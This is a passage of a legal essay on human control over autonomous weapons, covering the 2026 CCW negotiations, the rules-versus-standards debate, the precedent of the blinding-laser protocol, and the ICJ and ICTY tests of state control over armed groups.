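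Israel disliked the proviso for the opposite reason. It thought the words might require a human determination for each use, which in its view IHL does not demand and which is hard to reconcile with the idea of indirect control. It proposed saying only that humans exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use *will comply* with IHL. Under that version, a lawful result would be enough, however it came about. The proposed wording would add almost nothing to a duty to obey IHL, which is consistent with Israel's view that existing law is sufficient.

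The ICRC took a position between these. It repeated its view that people must control a weapon's effects, though not necessarily the weapon itself, and didn't regard this as a new rule. But it shared a concern, which it attributed to New Zealand, that compliance has to carry through from the determination into action.

### Whether the measures were duties or suggestions

Governments disagreed just as sharply about the list in paragraph 38. The ICRC said that every measure on it was required for autonomous weapons, though the details would vary from case to case. It pointed out that the list was already undemanding, since it set no maximum area or duration and, for several measures, required only that a user be able to take them. Bangladesh worried that permissive wording would make essential safeguards optional, and Pakistan did not want states to be able to pick whichever measures were convenient.

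Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or as cumulative. Israel called them practical tools and said the United States and South Korea shared its understanding. Israel also wanted the list of measures to be introduced with the words "can include, where appropriate."

The chair's opening line did not say whether the measures were mandatory or optional, and Norway praised it as clever for that reason. Pakistan wanted the measures to be mandatory but was willing to keep the line as the next best option. Diplomats often reach consensus this way, and it may have been the only way available. But the ambiguity also means that a government accused of ignoring a measure could reply that the text never required it, and the accuser could not show that it did.

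The December text had mentioned a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously, but the chair's September suggestions left this out as already covered by the "scale" of the operation. Norway accepted that reasoning but wanted the words restored, because requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes is a practical way of keeping a weapon in line with what its commander intended. Nigeria, Ireland, Portugal, Egypt and the ICRC also wanted them restored. The omission makes no difference for a munition with one warhead, but it matters when a commander releases forty munitions for a week, because limits on area and time would still allow forty separate strikes that nobody has considered individually.

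### What the report kept and lost

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and explained the changes, as another United Nations transcript records. He had deleted paragraph 34, which had succeeded a December provision that states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair thought "should" would weaken existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph and left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

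The deletion lowered the number of every later paragraph by one, and the numbering changed again before adoption, so a reference to "paragraph 36" is ambiguous unless it gives the date of the version.

| Version | Wording on the human role | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Part III: control 6, measures 7 |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Human judgement and control, not necessarily constant or direct | Control 36, context 37, measures 38 |
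| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | Control and human judgement | Control 35, context 36, measures 37 |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | Control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly | Control 35, measures 36, legal reviews 37 |

The numbers in the last row for control, measures and reviews follow from a statement that Türkiye made a few hours before adoption. The separate paragraph on context had apparently been removed by then or merged into paragraph 35. Türkiye also listed paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as using the word "must". It omitted the paragraphs on control and on the measures, though its list was not exhaustive. The December text had likewise said that human judgement and control was "needed", which is weaker than saying that states must ensure it.

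The text's description of the law that human control is supposed to serve also changed. The December text referred to "international law, in particular IHL". Israel wanted to mention only IHL, while Pakistan wanted to keep the broader phrase so that it would cover matters such as state responsibility. The United States suggested referring to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict, as the CCW's preamble does, and the chair adopted the suggestion. Norway thought the difference was small, since any human rights law that applies in armed conflict would still be covered.

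The wording on what users have to understand also changed. In December, states were to ensure, through testing and training, that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". The chair said on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the new draft states were to ensure only that people *can* understand, and he described the adopted report in the same way. In the radar mission, the staff could have found out that some weather radars match the munition's profile, but nobody had. That failure would have counted against them under the December wording but might not under the new wording.

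Governments described other losses when they discussed the report the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama said the report lacked guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, and that it left out ethical considerations, which the December text had included. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree when and how states should review weapons they have modified. France mentioned the same gap, along with missing details on testing and on how accountability would work in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some fundamental changes at the last minute.

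Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but still gave states enough to start negotiating. Switzerland also regretted the omissions and took much the same view.

### Which weapons the agreement covers

The group also agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon for the first time. Paragraph 25 covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that could find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. The definition counts only attacks that result in loss of life.

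Before adoption, the chair put some shared understandings of this paragraph on the record. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, not on what it was designed for. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as one particular formation, from a category within which the system picks. A weapon that picks within a category still meets the definition. The radar munition therefore meets it, because its commander chose a type of transmitter and the munition found the actual one. The distinction resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for missiles fired at one particular line of tanks.

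In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts that the definition is as settled as it looks. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser, although the chair had told the group that it means the same as the old. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon system.

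The problem Sari raises with the definition also makes the paragraph on control harder to apply. A commander can set a perimeter and a time limit for one munition. But if the system consists of whatever sensors and launchers combine during the attack, the commander may not know which components need limits, or who else is giving them instructions.

### What Türkiye and Russia said the words mean

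Türkiye joined the consensus but asked the meeting to record its conditions. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, it said that the references to control and human judgement establish no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase. It understood "must" in the report to reflect existing obligations, which apply to each state only as far as that state has accepted them. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it added that accepting the report was not an admission that its contents are customary law, which would bind Türkiye even though it has not joined the protocol.

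No other government had to agree with Türkiye's statement, and how much it would count in interpreting a later treaty is a separate question. The statement is less extreme than it may appear. The ICRC, which wants a treaty, also says that the duty to control a weapon's effects comes from existing IHL, and Norway and Ireland also deny that control has to be constant and direct. Türkiye differs from them in opposing the use of the group's work as a basis for a binding instrument.

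Russia's position would weaken the standard more. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that human control was important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but that states should decide for themselves what forms and methods it takes. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war causes.

States need some freedom to choose their form of control. A navy defending a ship and an infantry unit in a town will control their weapons differently, and even the ICRC leaves the details to vary. But if the choice belongs entirely to the state, no one else can say that the form it chose was not enough. The government that burned the bus can answer every complaint by saying that setting a signature, an area and an hour is its form of control. Russia did not go quite that far, since it accepts that IHL applies in full and another state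 could still accuse it of an indiscriminate attack. But that accusation would rest on IHL, not on a requirement of human control.

### The November mandate

The report recommended that the Review Conference, where the CCW's parties periodically take stock of the treaty, endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Support for moving to negotiations had grown. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70.

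At the September preparatory meeting, Austria and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate, and Switzerland said it still aimed for a binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments. Panama saw little value in repeating the same discussions, and suggested that a group without a negotiating mandate should meet for at most five days a year. It also raised Article 8 of the Convention, which allows a majority of the parties to convene a conference to consider a new protocol.

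Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. India wanted time for structured deliberation and a place for governments to compare how they were applying the agreed elements at home. The United States cared less about what to call the mandate than about how the group would work, and asked for several years, more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

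Peru's ambassador was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, Peru had welcomed the provisions on accountability as major achievements during the expert group's last week, especially the recognition that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

On 21 November 2026 the Review Conference agreed on the two-year drafting mandate but left the instrument's legal status open. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Supporters of a treaty now have a deadline and a drafting task, which the discussions before 2024 lacked. Opponents can still insist at the end that the result is only a declaration.

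The UN General Assembly offers another route, because it decides by vote and no single state can block it. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly reaffirmed that a weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL "must not be used", a principle that even opponents of a treaty accept. A majority could also start treaty negotiations without American or Russian consent. Russia told the preparatory meeting that taking the subject to other forums would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also advised against moving the talks, because the CCW brings together states with different military capabilities and security interests. A treaty drafted elsewhere could contain a much stronger control clause but would not bind a military power that refused to join.

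## Can a treaty bind states with a term it does not define?

Critics of "meaningful human control" often conflate two complaints. One is that an undefined phrase cannot be law, so a state that signed a treaty containing it would have promised nothing. The other is that the phrase would be law but would give poor guidance, because an officer planning an attack could not tell from it what to do. A treaty that binds states to nothing is worthless however sincerely they apply it, but one that gives poor guidance can still rule out the worst cases and may become clearer with use.

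An undefined term still excludes something if some conduct clearly breaches it. Driving blindfolded is certainly unreasonable, for example, even though nobody can say exactly when driving becomes unreasonable. The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, gives a clear case at each end. A well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does is surely in control of it. The person in Article 36's example, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, is not. Crootof concedes that the grey area in between is wide, but the second case is enough to show that the phrase rules some conduct out.

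A clause would bind no state if it made each state the sole judge of its own compliance, which is close to what Russia wanted in September 2026. This problem has little to do with vagueness, since a clause limiting every search to two hours "unless the state considers more time necessary" would have it too. If a treaty leaves a term undefined but does not let each state be the sole judge of its own compliance, other governments can at least argue that a state has misread the term.

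### Fixing the content before or after

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what the law requires, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves that to whoever judges the case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because its drafters have to work out beforehand what it will require. A standard tends to cost more later, because everyone who wants to obey it and every court that applies it has to interpret it. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

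Suppose a rule takes 100 units of work to write and 1 unit each time it is applied, while a standard takes 20 to write and 5 to apply. After twenty decisions, both have taken 120 units, and from then on the rule takes less work in total. But if technology makes the rule obsolete after every ten decisions, its drafters must spend another 100 units each time to replace it, and the standard always takes less work.

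Some facts about autonomous weapons favour a precise rule, and others favour a general standard. Officers might launch thousands of these weapons in a large war, and a rule would be easier to apply at that scale. An officer who knew, for example, that no munition may search more than four square kilometres for more than ten minutes would hardly need a lawyer. But the weapons change quickly, and a rule could become outdated because CCW states can revise a text only if none of them objects. A single limit would also forbid harmless missions over a desert or allow dangerous ones over a city.

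In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, offered a stricter definition, which requires a commander to have "full" awareness of the target area and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Crootof objects that, if applied to every attack, these conditions would outlaw many weapons that armed forces have long used. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that Crootof quotes, pointed out that a thrown rock cannot be called back either.

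A standard can become more detailed without becoming a rule. Kaplow separates the question of how detailed a law is from the question of when it gets its content. The CNAS definition of meaningful human control, for instance, requires informed decisions, sufficient information and proper training. Crootof expects that states would then argue about the meaning of "informed", "sufficient" and "proper". Those arguments would be narrower and easier to conduct with evidence, but somebody would still have to settle them.

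In domestic law, courts usually give a standard its meaning. Judges hear so many driving cases that "reasonable" gradually acquires a specific meaning that drivers and insurers can look up. Few targeting decisions come before a judge, so in practice the first people to interpret a control standard would be the lawyers of the armed force that wanted to use the weapon. The case for a standard is therefore weaker in the law of war than Kaplow's comparison alone would suggest, unless states find another way to give the term a shared meaning.

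### What states gain by leaving the term open

Diplomats call deliberate vagueness *constructive ambiguity*. Crootof thinks this vagueness may be the strength of "meaningful human control", partly because states often find it easier to agree on a broad principle first and work out its implications later. For example, governments accepted the right to life in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment, and they might never have accepted it if they had needed to settle those subjects first.

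That example supports a vague declaration better than a vague treaty, because the Universal Declaration was not a binding treaty. Binding human rights treaties came later, and several set up courts or committees that could hear complaints and interpret the treaties' terms. A weapons treaty with similarly vague terms but no such body would be much less likely to acquire a settled meaning.

Crootof's other reason is that an open term can outlast the technology its drafters had in mind. It can forbid the extremes and leave room for interpretation to adapt. Cyber operations, for example, happen so fast that requiring a person to approve every action would, in Crootof's view, dangerously impede defence as well as attack. A rule written for missiles could therefore be unworkable for software, but under a standard, states could ask what control people can realistically have over each. Crootof also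 expects states to make the term more concrete by applying it when they review new weapons.

### Who pays for the vagueness

Crootof imagines three states that all support meaningful human control. State X thinks an informed person must approve each action a weapon takes. State Y thinks it is enough for an operator to watch the weapon and be able to veto its actions. State Z thinks programming the weapon properly is sufficient control.

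All three could sign the same treaty in good faith. Suppose each owns the radar-hunting munition from the earlier example, which nobody can contact after launch. X and Y would have to withdraw theirs or fit them with a radio link, while Z would change nothing. If X complained, Z could reply that it was complying with the treaty as it had understood it when it signed. The treaty would then restrain the states that read it strictly, which probably needed it least. X's generals would soon ask why their country had given up a weapon that Z still had, and the easiest response would be to adopt Z's reading.

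A similar problem arose when states negotiated a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) recounts that the United Kingdom said a broadly worded draft would make it restrict its normal use of lasers, such as measuring the range to a target, to avoid any chance of blinding someone. This would have made its other weapons less accurate. A less scrupulous state could have signed the same text and kept using its lasers as before.

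States' support for the phrase is also weak evidence of existing law. If X, Y and Z mean different things by it, their support doesn't show that they have accepted the same duty. Some writers have nonetheless inferred from the lack of opposition that meaningful human control is already a rule of customary law.

An undefined term is even more harmful in an exception. *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) discusses a European Parliament resolution saying that autonomous weapons should be used only "as a last resort". Kakko regards this as a loophole because last resorts are always exceptional and open to interpretation. A government that is losing a war, for example, will readily conclude that autonomous weapons are its last resort.

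### Whether the wording causes the deadlock

Kakko wrote the paper as a research intern at SaferGlobe, a Finnish peace and security organisation, just after a CCW review conference had failed to produce a treaty. Kakko blames the deadlock partly on arguments over terms. The expert group's 2018 report listed the competing language as four verbs (such as "maintaining" and "ensuring"), six qualifiers (such as "meaningful" and "minimum level of") and eight nouns (such as "control" and "supervision"), which combine into 192 possible phrases. Russia said that "meaningful human control" politicised the discussion, and the United States wanted to replace human control with "responsible governance". Kakko proposes accepting the original phrase, at least in rudimentary form, and moving on to regulation.

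Heather Roff, who helped Moyes develop the concept, was more pessimistic two years later. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff complains that the requirements for control have become "sliding goal posts" and that ten years of work have brought little clarity. According to Roff, Moyes said privately that the phrase was a "political concept", designed to get states to negotiate a ban. Roff also thinks "appropriate human judgment", the phrase the United States prefers, means essentially the same thing when one considers what the law requires.

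If Roff is right about that, the argument over adjectives has wasted a great deal of time, but a different phrase would probably not have prevented the disagreement. In 2026, governments argued just as hard over a text without "meaningful" in it. They disagreed about control after launch. Accepting Kakko's advice might have saved some meetings, but the same dispute would have come back as soon as somebody proposed a clause about recalling munitions.

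Zamani's objection in the Lieber Institute article is more about enforcement than delay. "Meaningful human control" is not a recognised military term, and one hard case is software that plans operations, which might entirely replace the human staff who do this work today. Zamani asks whether the phrase would ban such software or only require safeguards, such as a way to switch it off.

Zamani does see a use for the phrase as a framework for institutions, where it could shape how governments review weapons and what safeguards they put in place before deployment. Kaplow's costs help explain why this use is more promising. A ministry reviewing a new munition makes one decision over several months and can consult lawyers and engineers about what "meaningful" requires, while a crew may have to make many decisions in an hour. The undefined word could therefore be tolerable in a duty to review weapons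 but nearly useless in instructions for firing them.

### The ban on unnecessary suffering

The laws of war already contain the term "unnecessary suffering", which is at least as vague as "meaningful human control". The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding bullets, condemned weapons that uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibited arms "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", and Additional Protocol I repeats the ban, adding the words "superfluous injury". None of these treaties defines how much suffering is necessary.

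In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had to apply the ban on unnecessary suffering to nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits their threat or use. The *Advisory Opinion on the Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* called the ban one of the "cardinal principles" of humanitarian law and explained unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". It also said that the fundamental rules of humanitarian law bind every state, including those that never ratified the treaties, and apply to future weapons as well as past ones. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all accepted that humanitarian law governed nuclear weapons.

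It is therefore hard to argue that an undefined term cannot be law. The Court's explanation also shows that this term is workable because it compares the harm with a military purpose. If two bullets stop a soldier equally well and one of them also expands in the body, the extra injury serves no purpose. "Meaningful" alone provides no such comparison, so a treaty would have to say what the control is for, such as enabling an attacker to tell civilians from soldiers.

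The Court said that using nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict and would generally be contrary to it. But it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, which passed on the President's casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against it had also rejected the Court's finding that no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons existed, so the split was not simply between supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons.

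It would be a little unfair for critics of vague terms to cite this as a failure in the case that mattered most, because standards work best on particular facts and the Court had hardly any. The General Assembly had asked about every possible circumstance, and none of the states defending limited use had told the Court precisely when such use would be justified. The judges also took account of the right of self-defence and the long practice of deterrence. Still, states that want a definite answer about a particular weapon would be unwise to rely on a general principle for it.

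### Why blinding lasers needed their own protocol

Governments had learned this before the Court gave its opinion. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution at a Red Cross conference that treated the use of lasers against people as already illegal because it would cause unnecessary suffering. A few states interested in such weapons opposed it, and according to Doswald-Beck most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction.

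The ICRC then convened four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, who examined the technology, the medical effects and statistics on battlefield injuries. At the last meeting the experts still disagreed about whether the general ban covered blinding lasers, although the vast majority wanted a specific legal regulation. Opponents of regulation had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that American military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding people with lasers was lawful and would not cause unnecessary suffering.

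The argument is hard to settle because each side can choose its own comparison. Blindness is a terrible injury to inflict on a soldier who needs to be stopped only for an hour, but it is a lesser injury than death. No court was about to rule on it. Meanwhile, a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes, and the United States was preparing to manufacture a rifle-mounted system that could blind someone a kilometre away. In September 1995, after pressure from Human Rights Watch and members of Congress, the United States dropped its opposition to a new treaty. The CCW's parties adopted the protocol on 13 October.

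The negotiators replaced some vague language and kept some. They wanted to ban lasers "specifically" designed to blind, but the French delegation took this to mean *exclusively* designed to blind, while the American delegation thought it also covered lasers with other functions. The ICRC urged them to remove the ambiguity, and the conference did so in ten days. The final text bans lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". States X, Y and Z could also clarify a term they read differently if they wanted to.

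The definition of blindness was less successful. The United States wanted a precise figure so that people could tell whether a state had complied. The protocol uses visual acuity below 20/200, which means being unable to see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200. An eye specialist told delegates that the figure was a poor fit because it measures how blurred someone's sight is, while lasers destroy parts of the retina. The delegates kept it because it was the only internationally recognised measure, and added a description of serious, irreversible loss of sight. A numerical limit on an autonomous weapon's search area could be a similarly poor fit if states chose it because it was easy to measure.

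The protocol entered into force in July 1998. In a press release reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC said that the new ban confirmed the existing duty not to cause unnecessary suffering. That duty had given Sweden a legal argument before any treaty mentioned lasers, but only a specific text bound the governments whose lawyers had rejected the argument. Meaningful human control could work similarly, as a general duty to which states later add bans on particular weapons or uses. But the laser ban was an easier case because hardly anyone had deployed the weapons. Radar-hunting munitions are already in service, and their owners would have more to lose.

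### A duty on states and a crime for individuals

Vagueness is a more serious problem in criminal law, because a person convicted under a vague standard may go to prison, while a state that misreads one may have to change its practice or pay compensation. Under the principle of legality, or *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law"), people must be able to know beforehand what criminal law forbids. When the UN set up a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, the Secretary-General said that this principle required the tribunal to apply rules of humanitarian law that were "beyond any doubt" part of customary law.

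Article 22 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly and not to extend it by analogy. If the definition is ambiguous, they must resolve the ambiguity in favour of the accused.

Suppose a treaty made it a crime to use an autonomous weapon "without meaningful human control", and prosecutors charged the commander whose munition killed the two weather technicians. They would point out that the information was six hours old and that the munition could not be recalled. The defence would say, as State Z does, that choosing the target profile, the area and the time limit was control enough. If the judges thought both readings were reasonable, Article 22 would require them to acquit. But a tribunal deciding whether the *state* had broken the treaty could choose the better reading and find a breach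 on the same facts. A court might still convict an officer who had someone press a button whenever a light came on, but few cases will be that clear.

The Rome Statute's drafters were cautious about the term "unnecessary suffering" for much the same reason. Under Article 8, using a weapon that causes such suffering is a war crime only if the weapon is also subject to a comprehensive prohibition and listed in an annex to the statute. The drafters left the annex to be written later. In 2017, the Court's member states criminalised the use of blinding lasers by adding a separate offence, with wording taken from the 1995 protocol.

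The negotiators of that protocol had also worried about prosecutions. An early draft prohibited the use of laser beams to blind people. The British and American delegations feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a range-finder would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the concern should be for the potential victims. It suggested a ban on *ordering* the use of lasers to blind, but China objected that this would not cover a soldier who used one that way on his own initiative. The final Article 2 put the duty on states, which must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people, including by training their forces.

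A treaty on autonomous weapons could make the same division, with a broad duty of control for states and a much narrower crime for individuals. Even a well-drafted crime would not cover every death. Crootof describes a commander who makes an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, which then does something unpredictable and gravely unlawful. The commander may well have had meaningful control, and since nobody acted wilfully, Crootof thinks nobody would be guilty under current international criminal law. Crootof would instead make states liable for "war torts", serious violations for which a state owes compensation even if no individual is to blame. The technicians' families might then have a claim against the state that launched the munition, whether or not a court could convict the commander.

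## How did courts decide when a state controls an armed group?

No treaty specifies how much control over an armed group makes a state responsible for what the group does, but judges have already had to decide cases on that question. Most arose because a government sponsored rebels abroad and the rebels killed civilians. The victims' state says that the sponsor controlled the rebels and is responsible for the killings, and the sponsor denies it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) and the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) gave different answers on how much control is enough, and the facts of their cases explain much of what lawyers now mean by "control".

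The hypothetical bus attack raises the same problem. The state that supplied the loitering munitions had a kind of control over the armed group, because it could have threatened to send no more.

### Nicaragua and the contras

Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 for supporting the contras, rebels fighting its Sandinista government. The United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction, lost, and withdrew, so the judges decided the merits without it.

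In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the ICJ (1986) found that American agencies had largely financed, trained, armed and organised the FDN, one of the two main contra groups. According to press reports before the Court, the contras grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, said in an affidavit that the CIA had chosen or approved the group's political leaders and general staff. The Court also accepted that the contras had planned several operations closely with American advisers, relying on American intelligence and supply aircraft.

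Nicaragua's broadest argument was that the contras had no real autonomy, so everything they did was an act of the United States. The Court asked whether they depended on the United States so completely that they should legally count as an organ of its government, like its army. A state is responsible for what its army does on duty, even when the soldiers disobey orders. A finding of *complete dependence* would therefore have made the United States responsible for the contras' killings without the Court having to examine each one.

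In 1983 a congressional committee called the contras an independent force that the United States could control only by ending its aid. The Court observed in paragraph 109 that the contras relied on this aid so heavily that the power to end it gave the United States potential control. The contras kept fighting after the military aid stopped in October 1984, so they cannot have depended on it completely by then, though they apparently had in the early years. Even for those years, the Court had too little evidence of how far the United States had actually used the power that this dependence gave it.

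The United States might still have controlled particular operations without controlling the whole force. In paragraph 115, the Court said that even a "preponderant or decisive" part in financing, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough by itself. The contras could well have committed abuses without US control. To hold the United States responsible for those abuses, Nicaragua had to prove that it had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which they occurred.

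Nicaragua pointed out that new American money had preceded every contra offensive. The Court accepted in paragraph 103 that the contras might have had to wait for the money before attacking, but said it did not follow that the United States had planned each offensive or had paid in order to start it.

The judges did hold the United States responsible for another series of attacks, on Nicaraguan ports, oil installations and a naval base. In paragraph 86, the ICJ described how the CIA provided a mother ship, the American government supplied speedboats and guns, and Latin Americans in the CIA's pay, known as "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets", carried out the raids. Nicaragua could not prove that American military personnel had taken a direct part, but American agents had joined in the "planning, direction, support and execution" of the operations. Comparing the raiders with the contras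 clarifies the test more than the word "effective" does. The United States paid and armed both groups, but it also helped direct the raids.

Paragraph 115 left unclear whether a state must have directed the abuses to be responsible for them, or only controlled the operations during which they happened. In one sentence the Court referred to proof that the United States had "directed or enforced" the abuses, and in another to control of the operations. If an American adviser had directed an attack on a village, and the contras had then shot their prisoners on their own initiative, the United States would have controlled the operation without directing the killings. The Court did not have to say whether that was enough to make the United States responsible, because Nicaragua had not proved either direction or control.

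The United States was still responsible for its own conduct. In 1983 the CIA had given the contras a manual that recommended "neutralizing" judges and local officials. The Court found that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by doing so, but it did not attribute any resulting killings to the United States. A state that gave an armed group loitering munitions and advised it to fire them at civilian buses would be in much the same position.

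### Whether support for rebels is an armed attack

*Nicaragua* also raised a *jus ad bellum* question, for which the Court used a different test. The United States said it was defending El Salvador and accused Nicaragua of arming rebels there. A state may use force in self-defence, or to defend another state that asks for help, only if there has been an "armed attack".

According to paragraph 195, a state can commit an armed attack by sending armed bands into another country, or by being substantially involved in sending them. Their operation must have the "scale and effects" of an armed attack by regular troops, so a mere border incident does not qualify. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, though it may be an unlawful threat or use of force, or unlawful intervention. Nicaragua's alleged arms shipments therefore could not have justified the American response,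 even if its government had organised them.

The Court made a similar distinction about American help for the contras. It held in paragraph 228 that arming and training them involved the threat or use of force against Nicaragua, while giving them money was intervention but not force. Self-defence did not excuse the arming and training, so the United States had violated the ban on force, even though the Court attributed none of the contras' own abuses to it. Likewise, the state that supplied the munitions for the bus attack may have used force unlawfully by arming the group, even if it knew nothing about the launch.

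### Tadić and the army that changed its name

Thirteen years later, the ICTY needed a test of control to decide whether a war was international. Prosecutors had accused Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, of crimes around Prijedor in north-western Bosnia in 1992. The charges included "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, war crimes that exist only in international armed conflicts. Although the war was between Bosnia's government and Bosnian Serb forces, it would be international if the Bosnian Serbs were fighting on behalf of neighbouring Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. The ICJ had avoided a similar question in 1986 because the minimum humanitarian rules it applied are the same in both kinds of war.

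The Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia on 19 May 1992, leaving behind a new Bosnian Serb army, which attacked the town of Kozarac on 24 May. The trial judges applied the effective control test and found that Yugoslavia did not have effective control of the new army after the withdrawal. They therefore acquitted Tadić of the grave breaches, and the prosecution appealed.

On appeal, the ICTY (1999) concluded that humanitarian law contained no definition of control (para. 98), so it borrowed from the law of state responsibility. The judges thought that a court classifying a war and a court attributing a killing both have to decide whether a group is acting for a state, and must logically use the same test. They therefore could not adopt a looser test for classification without also rejecting the ICJ's test for attribution, which they called unpersuasive.

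The judges' main argument was that members of an army or a disciplined militia normally follow a chain of command, so a government that helps to run the organisation can influence what they do without giving each of them orders. States are also responsible for the acts of their own soldiers who disobey orders. The judges reasoned that governments would use the absence of specific instructions as a pretext if it were enough to let them escape responsibility.

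Paragraphs 131 and 137 set out the resulting *overall control* test. Giving a group money, weapons and training is still not enough. The state must also have a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions, but it need not choose the targets, plan every operation or order the unlawful conduct.

The ICTY kept a stricter test for individuals and for groups with no military structure. A state answers for what they do only if it gave specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards. The judges cited the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ had found no proof that any Iranian authority told the militants to take the embassy, so it did not treat the seizure as Iran's act. It held Iran responsible for the militants' conduct only once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. The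 distinction is reasonable, because a crowd has no officers through whom a government could exercise general control.

After the Yugoslav army withdrew in May 1992, the Bosnian Serb army had largely the same troops, officers and weapons as before, and Yugoslavia still paid the officers. Judge McDonald, who had dissented at the trial, called the creation of the new army "a legal fiction". The trial majority had inferred from the two armies' shared aims that Yugoslavia had little need to control the Bosnian Serbs. The appeal judges thought the shared aims showed why the trial court should not have looked for special orders from Belgrade, since commanders who already agree rarely need them. They also found that Belgrade had deliberately disguised its role, and worried that accepting the disguise would show other governments how to evade responsibility. They concluded that Yugoslavia had overall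 control and convicted Tadić of grave breaches.

The judges found further evidence of control in what happened when the support stopped. Yugoslavia appeared to cut off the Bosnian Serbs in August 1994, and they soon had little choice but to accept its authority. A year later they agreed to let Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, lead a joint delegation to the peace talks. The contras, by contrast, kept fighting after they lost their military aid.

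The contras might well have met the overall control test, because the United States had trained and equipped them and helped plan a number of their operations, which is roughly what paragraph 137 requires. The result is not certain, because the ICTY wanted stronger evidence when the fighting takes place outside the sponsor's territory. It also thought control would be easier to prove if the sponsor was a neighbour trying to enlarge its territory, which was true of Yugoslavia but not of the United States. But the ICJ had said that even choosing the contras' targets and planning their whole operation would not be enough, so the two tests can produce different results.

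The ICTY was less convincing when it claimed that earlier decisions supported its test. It relied mainly on four:

- In *Stephens*, a commission held Mexico responsible for a member of an irregular auxiliary of its own army.
- In *Yeager*, a tribunal held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who were doing the work of police and customs officers.
- In *Loizidou*, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the authorities in northern Cyprus, where it had large numbers of troops.
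- In *Jorgić*, a German court was deciding, as the ICTY was, whether the war in Bosnia was international.

None of these decisions made a state answer for the crimes of a rebel army that it sponsored abroad.

### Why the ICJ kept its own test

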